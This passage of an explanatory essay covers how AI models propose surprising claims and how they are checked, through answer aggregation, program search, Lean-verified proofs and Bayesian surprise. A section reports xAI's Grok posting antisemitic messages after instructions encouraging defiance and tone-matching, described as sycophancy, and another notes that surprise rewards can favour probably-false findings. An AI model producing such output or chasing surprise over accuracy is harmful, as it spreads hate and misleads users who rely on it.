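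These results are evidence against a fixed trade-off between avoiding errors and producing new ideas. But they provide little evidence about rare facts, because they measure wording. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" probably scores zero for originality, even if very few of a model's samples contain it, and a made-up date can score well.

### Reading the answers instead of counting them

A majority vote uses only the final answer from each sample. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a model, AggLM, to read eight complete solutions to a mathematics problem and then write its own. They told it that any, all or none of the eight might be correct. During training it received 1 point if its final answer matched the answer key and 0 if it didn't, so agreeing with the majority was not rewarded by itself.

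One problem uses coins of 1, 10 and 25 cents and asks how many amounts from 1 to 1,000 cents can be paid with the fewest possible coins by always taking the largest coin that fits. This rule fails for 42 cents, where it uses nine coins (25, 10 and seven 1s) instead of six (four 10s and two 1s). Only one of the eight solutions had the right answer, 610, so that answer has a q of 1/8. AggLM compared the solutions' reasoning, worked through the amounts where the rule fails and chose 610.

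Zhao and colleagues tested AggLM on four competitions with 30 problems each. The solutions came from Qwen3-1.7B, the small model from which they had built AggLM:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 50.9% | 35.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Majority vote of eight | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| Same model, not trained to combine solutions | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
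| AggLM | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| At least one of the eight correct | 76.5% | 61.4% | 36.7% | 44.3% |

On average, AggLM closed about a third of the gap between the vote and the last row. It gained most where the leading answer had few votes, and did about as well as the vote where most solutions agreed. It also improved on the vote when a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the solutions.

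The choice of training examples mattered a great deal. When Zhao and colleagues trained only on cases where the majority was wrong, average accuracy was 41.7%, slightly below the 42.4% of a plain vote. A model that has seen only wrong majorities may learn to distrust all majorities. They got the best results by adding a moderate number of cases where the majority was right.

AggLM depends on the solutions containing something to check. A reader can find the faulty step in a calculation, but if eight samples each give only a different birthday for the same person, the reader can't tell from them which is right. The method would be more useful for factual questions if the samples quoted their sources.

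### Propose first, test afterwards

A test can also come from outside the model. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in 2023, a language model writes many short programs. Ordinary software runs each program and scores the result, and the best ones go back into the prompt as a starting point for new programs.

One of the problems FunSearch worked on resembles the card game Set, in which each card has four features and players look for three cards that are all the same or all different in each feature. A player can lay out at most 20 of the 81 cards without such a trio. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a trio had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512. This is easy to check, because any two cards determine the third that would complete a trio, so a computer only has to go through 130,816 pairs. The check doesn't depend on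 whether a mathematician would have expected the collection to exist. The bonus for unlikely proofs in He and colleagues' theorem-proving experiments was safe for the same reason.

The quality of the test matters more when the proposals are more surprising, because fewer of them are likely to be right. If one proposal in 1,000 is right, and the test passes every right one but also 1% of the wrong ones, only about 9% of the proposals that pass are right. If the test passes only one wrong proposal in a million, nearly all of those that pass are right.

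People and models sometimes divide the work of producing and testing a surprising claim. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), many physicists expected that a certain interaction between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, would not occur. A new paper showed that it can occur under specific conditions. GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for it, another OpenAI model proved the formula, and the researchers behind the paper verified the proof. Anthropic (2026), in a roundup of research news, regards the existence of the interaction as the main result and says that people identified the problem while models simplified and generalised. This makes the case a weaker example of a model proposing something unlikely than it first appears, but it is still a good example of a model's guess being tested instead of taken on trust.

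A surprising claim can rest on far more work than any group of reviewers could follow. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, sometimes break down. That could be as much as 880,000 hours of work.

### When a computer checks the proof

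Lean, the program that checked the proofs in He and colleagues' experiments, can also check research mathematics. A proof that passes supports a surprising theorem as strongly as an expected one, so p goes to nearly 1 whatever q was. But this p applies only to the statement in the Lean code, which may differ from the one announced.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can differ from the intended one. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A two-line version in Lean looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the formal statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would be noticed, since no proof of the statement could pass. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is harder to notice,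 because its proof passes.

OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, the theory of gluons, had a problem of this second kind. In October 2026 the company announced a Lean-checked proof that the theory without matter is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five physicists, chaired by David Gross, checked whether the formal definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was a bit too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed those too. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work it built on.

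The committee's approach is a good alternative to suppression. The committee worked out what the Lean code left unproved and ran a further test of that part, rather than asking whether a machine was likely to have solved such a problem.

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, but according to Xena, only 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw the Lean file and assumed it did would be too confident. Mathematicians have since found a sign error that led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

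Checking a statement can itself be a large job. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The definitions in the theorem alone take up about 5,600 lines of code, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest ones. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof passes the computer's check, since a mistaken definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

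### Surprise as a reason to look

A proof checker tests whatever it receives, but researchers with limited time have to choose what to test. Here surprise can be useful. A measure called Bayesian surprise looks at how far the evidence changes a belief:

Bayesian surprise = Σ (probability after) × log₂(probability after / probability before)

The sum runs over the possible answers, such as "true" and "false". Suppose a hypothesis starts at a probability of 10%. If an experiment raises it to 90%, the Bayesian surprise is about 2.5 bits. If the experiment raises it only to 12%, the surprise is 0.003 bits. The hypothesis was equally unexpected in both cases, with a surprisal of 3.3 bits, but only the first experiment provided much information. A drop from 90% to 10% also gives about 2.5 bits, so refuting a popular belief scores as high as confirming an unpopular one.

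AutoDiscovery, a system that Dhruv Agarwal, Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder and colleagues described in 2025, uses this measure as a reward. A language model proposes a hypothesis about a dataset, and the system tests it by analysing the data. The system records how likely the model rates the hypothesis before and after it is given the result, then explores further around the hypotheses whose ratings changed most. On 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more results that were surprising by this measure than rival methods did with the same budget. In a human evaluation, experts also found about two thirds of its discoveries surprising.

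A search like this can reward false findings. Out of 1,000 false hypotheses, a test with a 5% false alarm rate will seem to confirm about 50, and the least expected of those will earn the highest reward. Surprising results caused by bugs in the analysis will be rewarded too. Researchers can guard against this by using the reward only to decide what to investigate, then testing each finding again on data not used in the search.

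### Surprise as a goal

If the reward applies to what a model asserts, surprise becomes a goal in itself. Suppose the scoring rule imagined at the beginning, p minus 0.1 for every bit of surprisal, added the 0.1 instead of subtracting it. A claim with a 99% chance of being right that people expected half the time would score 1.09. A claim with a 2% chance of being right that people expected one time in 4,096 would score 1.22, so the rule would give the higher score to the claim that is probably false.

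Instructions alone can cause something similar. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic messages on the social network X, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction and deleted posts.

xAI later gave a different cause, a change to code outside the language model that was active for 16 hours and made Grok repeat views from users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI said it had used experiments to single out other instructions, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok had received both sets of instructions at about the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much the first set contributed.

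Read literally, the first instruction is reasonable, because "well substantiated" excludes everything Grok later said about Hitler. But the model has to apply that condition without any guidance from the instruction. The instruction also singles out claims by who would object to them. A rule to state what the evidence supports would cover the same true claims without suggesting that offence is a sign of truth. The instructions xAI blamed did not require evidence. They encouraged the model to defy one audience and agree with another, which is sycophancy toward a different user.

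### A worked answer

A chatbot can put much of this into an ordinary reply. The example below is invented, but the finding is real. It concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. The input is a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false or C is true", and the task is to find out whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis was that such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Suppose a student asks whether that is true of 3-SAT. A good answer would be:

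> No. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that solves every case of 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Computer scientists had widely assumed since 1999 that this was impossible, and many other results depend on that assumption, so older sources state the opposite. Lean has checked a proof of a slightly weaker version that is still enough to settle the question, and Anthropic has published its own proof. The old assumption has about a 1% chance of being true. You can check this by compiling OpenAI's Lean code and reading the theorem it states, or by working through Ryan O'Donnell's simpler written proof. None of this makes real software faster, because on any input a computer could hold, the new algorithm is no better than trying every combination.

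The answer begins with the unexpected finding, then gives the usual belief, the evidence, the level of confidence and a way to check the claim. Because the answer mentions the usual belief, a student who later finds it in a textbook will know why the textbook and the chatbot disagree, and won't conclude that the chatbot made a mistake.

The evidence has to justify the 99%. Suppose a specialist had given the hypothesis a 5% chance of being false, or odds of 1 to 19. Raising that to 99% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,900. One unchecked paper wouldn't be enough, because mistaken proofs of famous results are common. A Lean proof could be enough if it states the right theorem, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked that it does. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists two follow-up proofs that aim for simplicity, by O'Donnell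 and Shiva Kintali. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that a simpler refutation existed a month later. These proofs are less independent than separate discoveries, but each gave a mathematician a chance to find a flaw.

With 4.3 bits of surprisal, this answer would have stayed hidden under the imagined surprise penalty.

The last sentence of the answer keeps a true claim from misleading readers. Szeider calculated that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Readers who can't follow the proof can still check this calculation by running a short Python script that Szeider published.

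### When nobody can check

Many claims have no such test. Even in mathematics, a proof written in ordinary language may need a specialist to check it. OpenAI tried the ten research problems of the First Proof challenge, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

The Yang–Mills committee at first withheld OpenAI's proofs while it checked them, which drew criticism. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, because a result can then appear with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. But they also think a group that checks results shouldn't set its own rules for delaying them, so they will release what they receive until physicists have discussed the matter. They published the remaining proofs on 25 November, marked each one "unassessed" and listed the problems they already knew of.

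A chatbot can give a surprising answer and say how to test it. Suppose a historian asks who wrote an unsigned letter. Everyone credits a well-known poet, but the model finds that the spelling, which is the only surviving evidence, better matches the poet's sister. Suppose also that the model has attributed other letters from spelling alone, that those attributions were about as unlikely beforehand as this one, and that 60% were right when the author was later identified. The model should then say there is a 60% chance that the sister wrote the letter. It should add that historians credit the poet, that nobody has confirmed the new attribution, and that a signed letter from the same month could settle the question.

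When the user has to act on the answer, it also matters how serious an error would be. In open-rubric scoring, the question states this, and 60% confidence may fall below the threshold. If a pharmacist asks about an unusual dose, the model should recommend the established one, even if it has found a small trial that favours another. The model can still report the trial, say that nobody has repeated it, and advise against using the new dose until somebody does.
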